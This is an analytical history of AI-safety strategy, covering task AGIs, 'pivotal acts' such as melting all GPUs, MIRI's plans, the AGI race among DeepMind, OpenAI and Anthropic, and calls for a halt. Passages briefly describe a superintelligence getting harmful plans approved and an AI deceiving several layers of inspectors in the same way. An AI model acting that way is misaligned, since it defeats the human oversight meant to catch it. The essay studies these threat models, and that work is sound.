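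Christiano doubted that a task AGI was much safer than an AI that predicts what its users would tell it to do. The predicting AI could usually act on its predictions, while a task AGI would have to wait for people at every important decision and would soon fall behind. He thought most wrong predictions would be harmless, since an AI does not need to understand all human values to predict that its users won't order their own deaths. Yudkowsky feared that a powerful AI would find a plan that would kill people after they mistakenly approved it.

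If Christiano was right about the delays, a task AGI would be useful only to a developer with a large lead. Another commenter under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* recalled that people at MIRI expected such a lead, so they thought the first AGI would not need to be efficient. The leading companies of 2026 are close together, so this expectation looks doubtful so far.

A task AGI also tempts its operators more than a sovereign would, because it continues to obey them after launch. Each time they gave it an order, they could use it to enrich themselves or seize power, whereas the makers of a sovereign have no more say than anyone else once they have launched it. Arbital lists this temptation as the obvious disadvantage of a task AGI. Yudkowsky had designed CEV partly to keep a few programmers from deciding humanity's future, and the new plan brought that danger back.

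### What counts as a pivotal act

A task AGI that cured cancer would save millions of lives, but it would not stop another laboratory from building an unsafe AGI a year later. A sovereign would prevent this without instructions, but the operators of a task AGI have to think of a task that would prevent it. Yudkowsky calls such a task a pivotal act.

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Until late 2021, researchers also used "pivotal" for disasters, but they now use it only for events that secure a good outcome or make one much more likely. The page gives these examples:

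| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Could be pivotal | Making some people much more intelligent than anyone alive; uploading people and running them at very high speed; preventing all hostile superintelligences |
| Borderline | A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies; a widely used gene therapy that gives everyone an IQ of at least 120 |
| Not pivotal | Curing cancer; proving the Riemann hypothesis; making a billion dollars on the stock market |

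An act can be pivotal without solving alignment. If an AI uploaded fifty researchers and ran them 10,000 times faster than normal, in one week each would have about 190 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, but they would no longer be in a race with everyone else.

Yudkowsky made the definition strict because he expected people to stretch it. A researcher who wanted a grant for AI safety might choose an easy subject, such as truck drivers losing their jobs to robots. They could then argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Almost any research would count as relevant to survival if the definition allowed such long chains of reasoning.

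To show how large a change he had in mind, he returned to the deck of cards from his 2008 chapter. Some of the aces are now red, for good superintelligences, and the others are black. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while raising the chance of drawing a red ace from 50% to 51% would be "highly desirable" but not pivotal. The distinction is a useful reminder to look for large effects, but forty improvements of one percentage point each would do as much good as a single act that raised the chance from 50% to 90%. Someone who looks only for pivotal acts may overlook a plan made up of many modest measures.

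It is hard to find an act that is powerful enough to protect the world but simple enough for an AI to do safely. An AI that could only prove theorems from a fixed list might be quite safe, but nobody knows how to save the world with one. Another page titled *Pivotal act*, on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes Yudkowsky's best-known example, which is at the other extreme. An AI would build self-copying nanosystems and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. The AI in this example protects people with nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky had once wanted AI to protect them from.

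Yudkowsky did not mean it as an actual plan. Wei Dai wrote in 2025 that he had a different task in mind and kept it secret, though Dai thought that task had similar problems. Outsiders can't judge whether a secret task would work.

### MIRI's 2017 strategy and "AGI Ruin"

MIRI (2017) described a strategy of this kind in *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser*, an appeal for donations. It started from a good outcome and reasoned backwards to what would have to happen first:

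1. To choose a good long-run future, people need a stable period in which to think and learn.
2. They will have one only if somebody first ends the "acute risk period", in which AGI may cause an existential catastrophe within decades.
3. Ending that period will take some new technology.
4. Task AGIs are the likeliest means of developing the technology soon enough.
5. Developers should therefore build a "minimal aligned AGI", which has only the abilities it needs for this purpose.
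6. They will need a large enough lead to spend time on safety, and they must understand in detail how their system works.
7. Researchers must therefore steer early towards designs that people can understand and align.

MIRI used "minimal" to describe an AI with few abilities, but some readers thought MIRI wanted developers to do as little safety work as possible. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that developers should work as hard as they can on safety and also keep the AI's abilities few, because each extra ability is another thing they have to make safe.

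Other readers took the list for MIRI's own plan to build an AGI. MIRI said it was working only on the last step, and that the developer might be anything from a small company to a multinational project. In MIRI's view, the developer would need tight security, a strong commitment to the common good and leaders who understood the danger. The technical leaders would also need the power to delete the code even if managers without technical knowledge objected. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all these conditions.

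MIRI was asking which route would most probably lead to a good outcome, if one came about at all. Its answer could be correct even if that route was unlikely to succeed and most good outcomes would come from other routes. If that route had a 3% chance of success and four others had a 1% chance each, it would be the most likely single route, but the others would together be more likely to produce a good outcome. MIRI accepted in a footnote that other routes deserved some resources.

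By 2022 Yudkowsky had almost no hope for the pivotal act. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that he would settle for an AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not demand a proof of safety or an AI that shared human values exactly, but he thought researchers were not on course to meet even this lower standard.

He also argued that no weak pivotal act exists, because an AI that can stop everyone else from building AGI must be powerful enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. As in his 2008 chapter, its makers would have to succeed on their first try. They also couldn't wait long, because once a few projects had AGI, others would soon follow. In 2021 Yudkowsky had suggested that the delay might be anywhere from three months to two years.

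He thought the act needed a superintelligence because otherwise people could already do it, and he knew of no such act that people could do. But people leave many possible things undone because they disagree or have not tried. In 2022 no major government had tried to negotiate a worldwide halt to AGI, so nobody knew whether such a halt was possible. The argument is stronger if one small group must be able to carry out the act without anyone else's consent.

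### A remedy for the danger from other AI

The pivotal act kept much of the 2008 strategy. One project still had to get far enough ahead to change the world, and its first powerful AI had to work. The new plan also kept the breathing space that Yudkowsky had wanted in 2004. But MIRI's stable period would let people work out their considered wishes themselves, instead of having the sovereign do it for them.

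In MIRI's strategy, AI had become chiefly a remedy for the danger from other AI. The strategy no longer relied on the first AI to end disease, war and death. People might also use a task AGI against engineered germs or nuclear weapons, but the strategy did not depend on this.

This makes the case for building the AI much more conditional. In 2008 Yudkowsky could argue that people should want a Friendly AI even if nobody was building an unsafe one, because nanotechnology or something else would otherwise destroy them eventually. But a pivotal act against unsafe AGI has no purpose if nobody is going to build unsafe AGI. Anything else that reliably stopped people from building it would work just as well, and might not require anyone to build a dangerous AI first.

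### Trust, and the day after

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thought just planning a pivotal act could do harm. A developer that intends to shut down everyone else's AI by force gives its rivals and their governments good reason to distrust it. They may respond by working faster and sharing less, which worsens the race. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposed that many people and institutions should change humanity's course through many separate acts. He admitted this would take more coordination, but thought it might be more feasible and would involve less extreme risks.

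Someone who expects an unsafe AGI within two years can reply that such a process would finish too late. That is fair if the forecast is right, but a developer who acts on a wrong forecast may bring the dangerous AGI closer. Keeping the plan secret would not help much, since rivals might suspect it anyway, and it would prevent outsiders from finding mistakes. Dai pointed out that even after thousands of experts have studied a "provably secure" encryption method, somebody may find years later that the proof rested on a false assumption. A small, hurried team with a much harder problem is less likely to find its own mistakes.

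Dai also doubted that melting the GPUs would achieve much, because he thought everyone would start making new ones the next day and the race would resume. Rebuilding the factories would take years, so the act would at least cause a delay. But *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* complains that people wrongly use the term for delays of a few years or decades. A commenter there replied that a delay can be pivotal if people have a plan for using the time, so a six-year delay would be enough for a plan that needs six years to succeed.

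The other way to answer Dai's objection is to leave the nanosystems in place to melt every new GPU. The operators would then have permanent power to decide who may build computers. This would go beyond a single limited act and come close to the singleton that the task AGI was supposed to make unnecessary. Defenders of the idea therefore need either a good plan for the delay or a good reason to trust whoever runs the system afterwards.

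Another commenter on the same page thought people should drop the idea of a pivotal act. The commenter argued that engineers make a nuclear power station safe mainly by adding many layers of protection, and that heroic acts rarely save one. If each of five independent layers stops half of the accidents that reach it, only about 3% get through. A defender of pivotal acts answered that AGI is unlike anything before it, so a general rule about complex systems can't show that many small measures will be enough.

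The defender is right about that, but the novelty of AGI doesn't show that only one large act will work either. The calculation for the power station depends on the layers being independent, but an AI clever enough to deceive one set of inspectors may deceive the others in the same way. Layers of protection are therefore more promising against accidents and moderately capable AIs than against a hostile superintelligence.

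The case for one decisive act also depends on a particular picture of advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) criticised the habit of imagining superintelligence as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He proposed that general intelligence could instead take the form of many AI services, each doing particular kinds of work. Different institutions could then use these services to strengthen their defences, much as he had hoped in 1986 to use technical AI. But safe services wouldn't stop somebody from building an unsafe agent, so people would still need a way to detect it or defences strong enough to withstand it.

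In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, one of MIRI's defenders argued that an international ban on AI would itself be a pivotal act, and that MIRI, which later turned to policy, was still working towards one. But *What are "pivotal acts"?* reports that Yudkowsky meant the term for acts that use powerful AI. The written definition on Arbital doesn't require powerful AI. Its example of enhancing human intelligence doesn't mention AI, and it counts a world government with strict monitoring as a borderline case.

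The definition of a pivotal act matters because, if only an AI can perform one, then "somebody must perform one" implies that somebody must build a very powerful AI. That doesn't follow if a treaty counts. Governments could also agree to a treaty openly, which would avoid much of the distrust that worried Critch. But they would have to keep enforcing it, and if they could do so for only a few years, they would need a plan for using the time, as they would after melting the GPUs.

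## Whether the plan fed the race to build AGI, 2010 to 2026

While MIRI was working out what the first AGI should do, other people were raising money to build one. Several of them had read Yudkowsky or Bostrom, and some critics now think the two men's warnings helped start the race they feared. These critics say Yudkowsky and his circle drew talent and money into building superintelligence by presenting it as a way to save humanity, and its first builder as the person who would decide humanity's future.

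This could have happened in three ways:

- **Publicity.** People who would otherwise have ignored AGI heard that it was possible and enormously important.
- **Introductions and money.** Members of the circle put would-be builders in touch with investors, or invested themselves.
- **The careful-builder argument.** People who believed that somebody would build AGI anyway decided to do it first, because they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

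Showing that any of this happened does not prove the charge. The same research might have gone ahead at the same speed under other people, in which case the ideas changed only who did it. If the ideas did speed up AGI, they may also have made its builders more careful, which could matter more than the lost time.

### How three companies began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Legg had known Yudkowsky's ideas for years, as his comments on the 2008 essays show. According to a footnote in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he first came across the idea of AGI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky. Legg himself has given more credit to Ray Kurzweil, telling the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he formed his expectations about AGI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Yudkowsky still wanted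 superintelligence as soon as possible in 2000, so if his talk did influence Legg, it was not by warning him.

The evidence about funding is better. Yudkowsky's institute ran an annual conference, which the investor Peter Thiel helped to fund. According to the database LittleSis, Hassabis met Thiel there and won his backing for DeepMind. In the footnote, Dai writes that Yudkowsky introduced them, though Dai could not find out why. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree that DeepMind found one of its first important investors through Yudkowsky's circle. Another early investor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays. Very few investors would fund AGI research in 2010, so these contacts probably mattered more than they would have a few years later.

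Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which alarmed Elon Musk. He and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had both publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In May 2015 Altman e-mailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. The e-mail came out later in a lawsuit between them. That December they and several others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that was supposed to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

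OpenAI's founders accepted Yudkowsky's view that AGI was dangerous, but not his plan. They promised to share their research, and Altman and Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs in many hands could stop the occasional bad one. In the terms of the 2008 chapter, they relied on the majoritarian case instead of the first-mover effect. They soon stopped relying on it. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, told the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI.

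OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. But in October 2022 Altman told the board in an email, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, that he wanted to release a small language model before a rival did. He explained that such releases make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", so by then OpenAI was trying to keep competitors out, as any company might.

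In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman is a good source on why he started OpenAI, but he could not know whether AGI would have come later without Yudkowsky. He may also have been teasing Yudkowsky, who thought OpenAI might kill everyone. Yudkowsky had not wanted to accelerate AGI. In 2021 he wrote that the launch of OpenAI had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival, because it turned an early spirit of cooperation into a contest over who would own AGI.

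Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei had heard Yudkowsky explain his strategy at the 2013 meeting and was one of the three visitors who thought it was bad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he writes that he joined the field in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him that AI could speed up medical research, and that he soon came to see the risks as well. He founded Anthropic believing that a careful company could reduce the danger from other companies' models as well as its own.

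People who feared AI helped fund this company too. Tallinn led its first large investment round. Open Philanthropy had earlier given OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who had arranged the 2013 meeting, joined OpenAI's board in the hope of making it safer. These donors and investors wanted influence over safety, but their money also paid for research on more capable AI.

Founders can keep reusing the argument that AI needs a more careful builder, because each new company can become a rival that the next group distrusts. Altman wanted OpenAI to be an alternative to Google, and Amodei's group later wanted to build AI more carefully than OpenAI did.

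### Dai's five reasons and Byrnes's reply

In 2025 Wei Dai returned to the plan that he had first criticised in 2004. He argued that MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI was a bad one even on what people knew in 2013, and even if alignment had turned out to be easy. He gave five reasons:

1. MIRI would have been relying on its own new and controversial theory of what morality is.
2. A small team could not have found every hidden safety problem in time, so the plan was either pointless (if the team never launched its AI) or reckless (if it did).
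3. At some stage, a small group would have had the power to change or destroy the world.
4. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this if they had known about it, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules.
5. The plan predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and it made it very hard for people who wanted a pause to attract attention and money.

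In a reply that he said was about a quarter devil's advocacy, Steven Byrnes argued that Dai had conflated two things Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky tried to build a Friendly AI, and he also loudly warned people that superintelligence was coming and might kill them, which told them how important it would be. Byrnes argued that Yudkowsky could have given talks and introduced people to investors even if MIRI hadn't been trying to build anything, and that MIRI could have worked on its design without that publicity and networking.

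Byrnes doubted that the attempt to build Friendly AI had speeded up the race much by itself. He would be surprised if Hassabis had founded DeepMind to beat MIRI. He guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful, especially as DeepMind was following a very different technical approach. Byrnes thought there was a much stronger case that publicity about the danger of AI had brought AGI closer. But it had also helped create the field of alignment research, and he was inclined to favour telling people when their lives are at risk. He added that in 2004 Dai himself had recommended more publicity.

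Byrnes is probably right that nobody was racing against MIRI, a very small charity with no working program. But the plan could encourage people to imitate it even if they didn't see MIRI as a competitor. Yudkowsky was telling people that somebody had to build a safe superintelligence first, and anyone who doubted that MIRI could do it could conclude that they should do it themselves. Dai's fifth reason is therefore stronger as a complaint about what people learned from the plan than as a complaint about MIRI's research.

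Warning people about AGI can also make them want it, unlike warning them about asbestos. If a machine could outwit every army and laboratory on Earth, its owner might be able to do so too, and some listeners will be more interested in that than in the danger. The publicity might have done less harm if it had come with the advice that nobody should build the machine, but until the 2020s Yudkowsky's advice was that the right people should build it.

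Dai's claim that the plan crowded out calls for a pause is plausible but hard to test. In the same discussion, a researcher who entered the field after reading Yudkowsky's essays around 2011 remembered thinking that AI research would inevitably accelerate, that nobody could stop it, and that the best anyone could do was prepare the theory for a limited AGI that would shut down all other AI research. He now thinks this reasoning had many important flaws. One person's memory isn't evidence of how common the belief was, but Yudkowsky had argued in print for years that a halt would need everyone's cooperation.

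Byrnes thought the other four problems were real but unavoidable, because somebody would eventually build a superintelligence and face all of them. Even if that is true, it does not excuse making them arrive sooner. Dai had another answer, which applies to every company discussed here. When a commenter suggested that it might be right to build AGI first if somebody else was going to build it anyway, Dai refused to endorse the idea, because people tend to think of themselves as good and careful and of others as evil and reckless. If the rule is that careful people should build AGI, everybody who merely believes they are careful will follow it too.

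### Why one more careful team can make things worse

Researchers at Bostrom's institute had analyzed part of the danger before OpenAI existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes a race in which each team has a certain ability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most ability left wins, and the chance that its AI is safe equals the amount it gave up.

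Suppose every team knows how able the others are, and none sees any value in a rival's success. If the leader gives up more capability for safety than its lead over the next team, that team can overtake it by being less careful. So the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. If abilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1), so the winner's AI has on average a 33% chance of being safe with two teams and 17% with five.

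Hostility between teams matters as much as the number of teams. If each team thought a rival's safe AI was half as good as its own, the leader could give up twice its lead for safety, because the team behind it would have less reason to take risks to win. The careful-builder argument can do harm by adding teams and by encouraging each of them to see a rival's success as a disaster.

The model is very simple, with only one winner and no government to punish careless teams. But it gives a reason to doubt that adding a careful team necessarily helps. Two of its authors were also among the people whose writing had persuaded others that AGI was worth competing to build.

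Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman applied similar reasoning to governments in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argued that the beliefs that might lead the United States to race towards superintelligence also imply that a race would be very dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that is about to lose has good reason to attack or sabotage the leader first. Racing also leaves the leader less time to make sure it can control what it is building. In their view, both countries would do best if neither raced, and each would race only if it did not trust the other to hold back. This makes verification more useful than speed, though it does not help a country that has good evidence that its rival will race regardless.

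Scott Alexander thought that many people who talked about an AI race had picked up the phrase without its assumptions. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), he noted that developing electricity, cars or computers first made some inventors rich but hardly changed the balance of power, and that all developed countries now have all three. He argued that being first is decisive only if AI improves so suddenly that a rival six months behind has no time to catch up. The winner would then also have no time to correct mistakes in its AI, so the people with the best reason to race also have the best reason to worry about alignment. He allowed that if one group learned how to align AI and others would not cooperate, it would be better for that group to win. But in 2023 nobody knew how to align AI, so the argument for careful builders to get there first did not yet hold.

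### Critics from outside the circle

Dai and Alexander accept that superintelligence could be the most important invention in history. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms AI does now, and the philosopher Émile Torres see this belief as the problem. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they used the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, Extropianism, the rationalist community around Yudkowsky, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these movements supplied the motive for building AGI and that their ideals descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They also thought companies use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid answering for the harm they do.

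Gebru and Torres's most useful argument is that engineers can test a system built for a definite purpose against that purpose, but nobody can say in advance what to test for in a machine that is supposed to do everything. They therefore urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks. The objection is not decisive, because developers of general models do test them for particular dangers, such as helping to make a biological weapon. But Yudkowsky had also doubted, for a different reason, that tests could show a superintelligence was safe, and a company's list of passed tests would not reassure him or them.

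The history supports them in part, since many of the people who founded or funded the three companies knew one another and had read the same books. It gives less support to the idea that a single ideology drove the race. The movements in the acronym disagree about much, including whether anyone should build AGI, and Yudkowsky now wants to stop its development. An idea's origin is also weak evidence of whether it is true.

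By November 2026, critics with very different beliefs agreed at least that Anthropic deserved criticism. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories complain that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, even though it warns that people might lose control of such AI or that a few people might gain too much power from it. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

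Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that the list includes both safety researchers and people who want AI as fast as possible. Torres signed it, as did Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, which Torres blames for much of the ideology behind AGI. Such a mixed group can't be repeating one movement's doctrine, but its members may have signed for incompatible reasons. Someone who wants faster AI, for example, may have signed only because they dislike a company that asks for regulation.

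The center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it. It also said that in February 2026 the company dropped its promises to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and that it lobbied to weaken safety laws. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists evidence for these accusations, including the company's disclosure to investors that its model Claude writes over 90% of its code. The institute also cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as evidence that Anthropic's work on self-improvement has nearly doubled the speed of AI development.

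This is close to the original charge against Yudkowsky's plan, except that Anthropic's critics can point to its models. Yudkowsky never built a powerful AI, so his critics have to trace his influence through other people.

### The companies' answers

Altman has answered that an early start is safer. He wrote in 2023 that if AGI comes soon, it will probably improve more gradually, because there will be less spare computing power for it to suddenly start using. This argument follows from Bostrom's worry about faster hardware, but it holds only if developers do not also increase the supply of chips. OpenAI has since planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which gives chip makers a strong reason to produce more.

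DeepMind's founders looked for protection inside a larger company, and when they sold DeepMind to Google they asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses. Hassabis has also said that he would like the final steps towards AGI to be taken through an international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Neither those requests nor his proposal has prevented Google from competing hard with OpenAI and Anthropic.

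Amodei denies that Anthropic is trying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company publishes its safety methods, attracts the best staff and so puts pressure on others to match it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he adds that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments.

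He also admits the main difficulty, which is that Anthropic has more influence if it is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. An example with invented figures shows how this affects his claim that the company reduces the overall risk. Suppose that one existing company would build AGI with a 20% risk of disaster. A more careful company joins in, and competition leaves both with less time for testing, so the risk becomes 26% for the old company and 18% for the new one. If each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk rises to 22%, even though the newcomer's own risk is below the original 20%. If the newcomer's example also persuades the old company to adopt methods that lower its risk from 26% to 21%, the overall risk is 19.5%, slightly less than if the newcomer had stayed out.

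Amodei's story about recruits is evidence that rivals copy some of Anthropic's practices, but it does not show that the copying outweighs the extra speed. The strategy is also convenient for Anthropic, because it involves leading the market, which any company wants to do. Dai's warning about people who think themselves careful is therefore relevant, though Anthropic's belief in the strategy could still be correct.

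Amodei gave more evidence in October 2026, when he replied to nine criticisms from Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin criticised, among other things, Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its dropped promises to pause, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the company had made many expensive decisions for safety, such as supporting a California safety law, delaying its model Mythos and blocking requests that might help someone make a biological weapon. He called the computing deals ordinary business, said the changes to the company's pledges gave it necessary flexibility, and accepted that it could have handled some of the other matters better.

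The expensive decisions are evidence that Anthropic does not simply maximise profit. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought that even the best available company could fall short of good enough. The promises to pause are harder for Amodei to defend. A company that will stop by itself when its models become too dangerous offers protection that its rivals do not, but one that will stop only when others do offers much less and must depend on the government or its competitors for the rest. Amodei seems to have moved somewhat towards this view, since in September he called for the whole industry to slow down.

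### What would probably have happened anyway

The strongest reason to doubt the charge is that most of the important technical steps did not depend on anyone's fear or hope of superintelligence. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards. Google, Facebook and the Chinese company Baidu had plenty of ordinary uses for better software, and they were soon competing to hire people who could do such work. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, while trying to improve machine translation.

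Funding also followed technical results more closely than arguments. Yudkowsky published his chapter in 2008, but the large sums came after the image-recognition contest and, above all, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Meta spent heavily on AI although its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, thought fears of superintelligence were foolish. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) blames the present race on companies competing for market share and investors' money. That explains the race in 2026 well, but not in 2010, when AGI had no market and hardly any investors.

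The ideas also had some influence on technical progress. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026) says that Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the regular improvement in AI as developers add computing power and training. This discovery gave companies a reason to build ever larger models, because they could predict roughly what they would get for their money. Several of the people who made it were then working at OpenAI, which by Altman's account might not have existed without Yudkowsky. Somebody else would probably have noticed the same pattern, since it appears whenever people train models of different sizes, but they might not have bet so much money on it so soon.

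If believers in AGI were willing to spend four times as much on a model as ordinary companies, and the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, ordinary companies could afford the same model five years later. Better algorithms or an early success that convinced investors would shorten the delay. On rough assumptions like these, the ideas brought AGI forward by a few years at most, which still matters if researchers could have used those years to make it safer.

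Better evidence could reduce this uncertainty. Founders' private letters written before they had reputations to protect are more useful than their later interviews, and the lawsuit between Musk and Altman has made some of these letters public. Historians could ask DeepMind's early investors whether they would have backed it without meeting Yudkowsky or reading him, and whether anyone else had offered the money. They could also compare laboratories whose founders knew these ideas with those whose founders did not, to see which group took bigger risks on large models and which spent more on safety.

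On present evidence, Yudkowsky's circle probably had a large effect on who led the race and how they described their work, and a smaller effect on when the race began. Introductions and money mattered most around 2010, when DeepMind had few other places to get them. The careful-builder argument has had a longer influence because it gives companies a reason both to start and to keep going. Commercial demand would very likely have produced powerful AI without this influence, but the companies that built it might have found it harder to convince themselves that they were protecting humanity by hurrying.

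## Calls for a halt and claims that AI will protect us, 2022 to 2026

In February 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. A month later, Yudkowsky called on governments to stop AGI development everywhere, by force if necessary. For most of his career he had said that such a halt could not work. The companies he wanted to close were soon promising that AI would cure diseases and help democracies defend themselves. By the end of 2026 there was some evidence to test such promises.

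### Yudkowsky's doubts and Grace's case for slowing AI

In 2016 the science journalist John Horgan asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, what he would do as King of the World. Yudkowsky listed economic reforms, which he hoped would win his government enough goodwill to deal with AI. He would then put researchers on an island, pay them as well as the best hedge funds do, and let them work on AGI without publishing results that others could use. But he did not see how any law could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers, unless he had magical powers or an unshakeable regime.

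Eliezer Yudkowsky had hardly changed his mind by June 2022. In a passage of *AGI Ruin* that AI Impacts quotes, he guessed that five more developers would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He wrote that if the leading companies all held back, they would only delay the disaster, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

In December 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that people who feared AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it too easily. She wrote that they had spent years trying to design a perfectly good machine that could take over the world, yet thought it delusional to hope that many people might agree not to build a bad one. She suspected that they saw no value in a delay unless it could last forever.

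Grace pointed out that people often hold back valuable technologies. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone has tried to clone a human being, and countries reached this restraint with little explicit coordination. These examples show that demand for a technology doesn't guarantee its development, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because no government expected a military advantage from a strep vaccine.

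She also doubted that the competition to build AI was an ordinary arms race. In one of her games, two rivals each have ten units of wealth, and building powerful AI costs one unit. A rival that builds alone takes everything the other has. But if either of them builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. Each player's average gain or loss is then:

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
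|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

If the chance of disaster is below 45%, each player should build regardless of what the other does, and if it is above 90%, neither should ever build. Between those thresholds, each does best by copying the other, so both can safely hold back if each trusts the other to do the same. If extinction is ten times as bad as losing everything to a rival, the lower threshold falls to about 8%. The upper one stays at 90%, because in this game a rival's project is equally dangerous whether or not anyone joins it. So when the chance of disaster is below 90%, a country that is sure its rival will build still has a reason to build, even if it greatly fears extinction. A halt then depends on verification, as in the race that Katzke and Futerman described.

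Grace mentioned the old argument that advanced AI might lower the total risk to humanity by helping with other dangers. As an example, she quoted Nick Beckstead, who had concluded in 2015 that speeding up AI could reduce people's exposure to the most extreme risks. She said she had not heard the argument recently, so people who worried about AI were apparently making it less often.

### The call for a moratorium

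In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky 2023), an article for *Time*, he pointed out that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of that year. He argued that making superhuman AI safe might well take at least half as long, and that if the first attempt failed, nobody would survive to learn from it.

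He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the large computer clusters, track every GPU sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the limit as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he argued that the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

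This last proposal alarmed many readers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that it made sense for someone as sure of disaster as Yudkowsky, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the risk below 20%. That seems not quite right. The policy can make sense at a 20% risk, but only if it stops most of the dangerous work. To use invented figures, suppose AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a nuclear war would kill half of humanity. If an enforced moratorium halves the risk from AI but adds a 5% chance of nuclear war, expected deaths fall from 20% of humanity to 12.5%. If secret projects keep the risk from AI at 18%, expected deaths rise to 20.5%.

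Another commenter mentioned two precedents, Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and of a suspected Syrian one in 2007. Neither attack started a war, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. A threat of airstrikes might deter a small country from hosting a secret cluster, but a halt that includes the United States and China would require both to agree. Bostrom's 2002 plan for dangerous assemblers, whose last step was also a pre-emptive attack, has the same limitation.

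### MIRI changes its strategy

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI similarly made its first objective an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

The update gives two main reasons for the change. MIRI had lost hope in its research, and had admitted in 2020 that the programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. It had also become somewhat more hopeful about the public. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests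 how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

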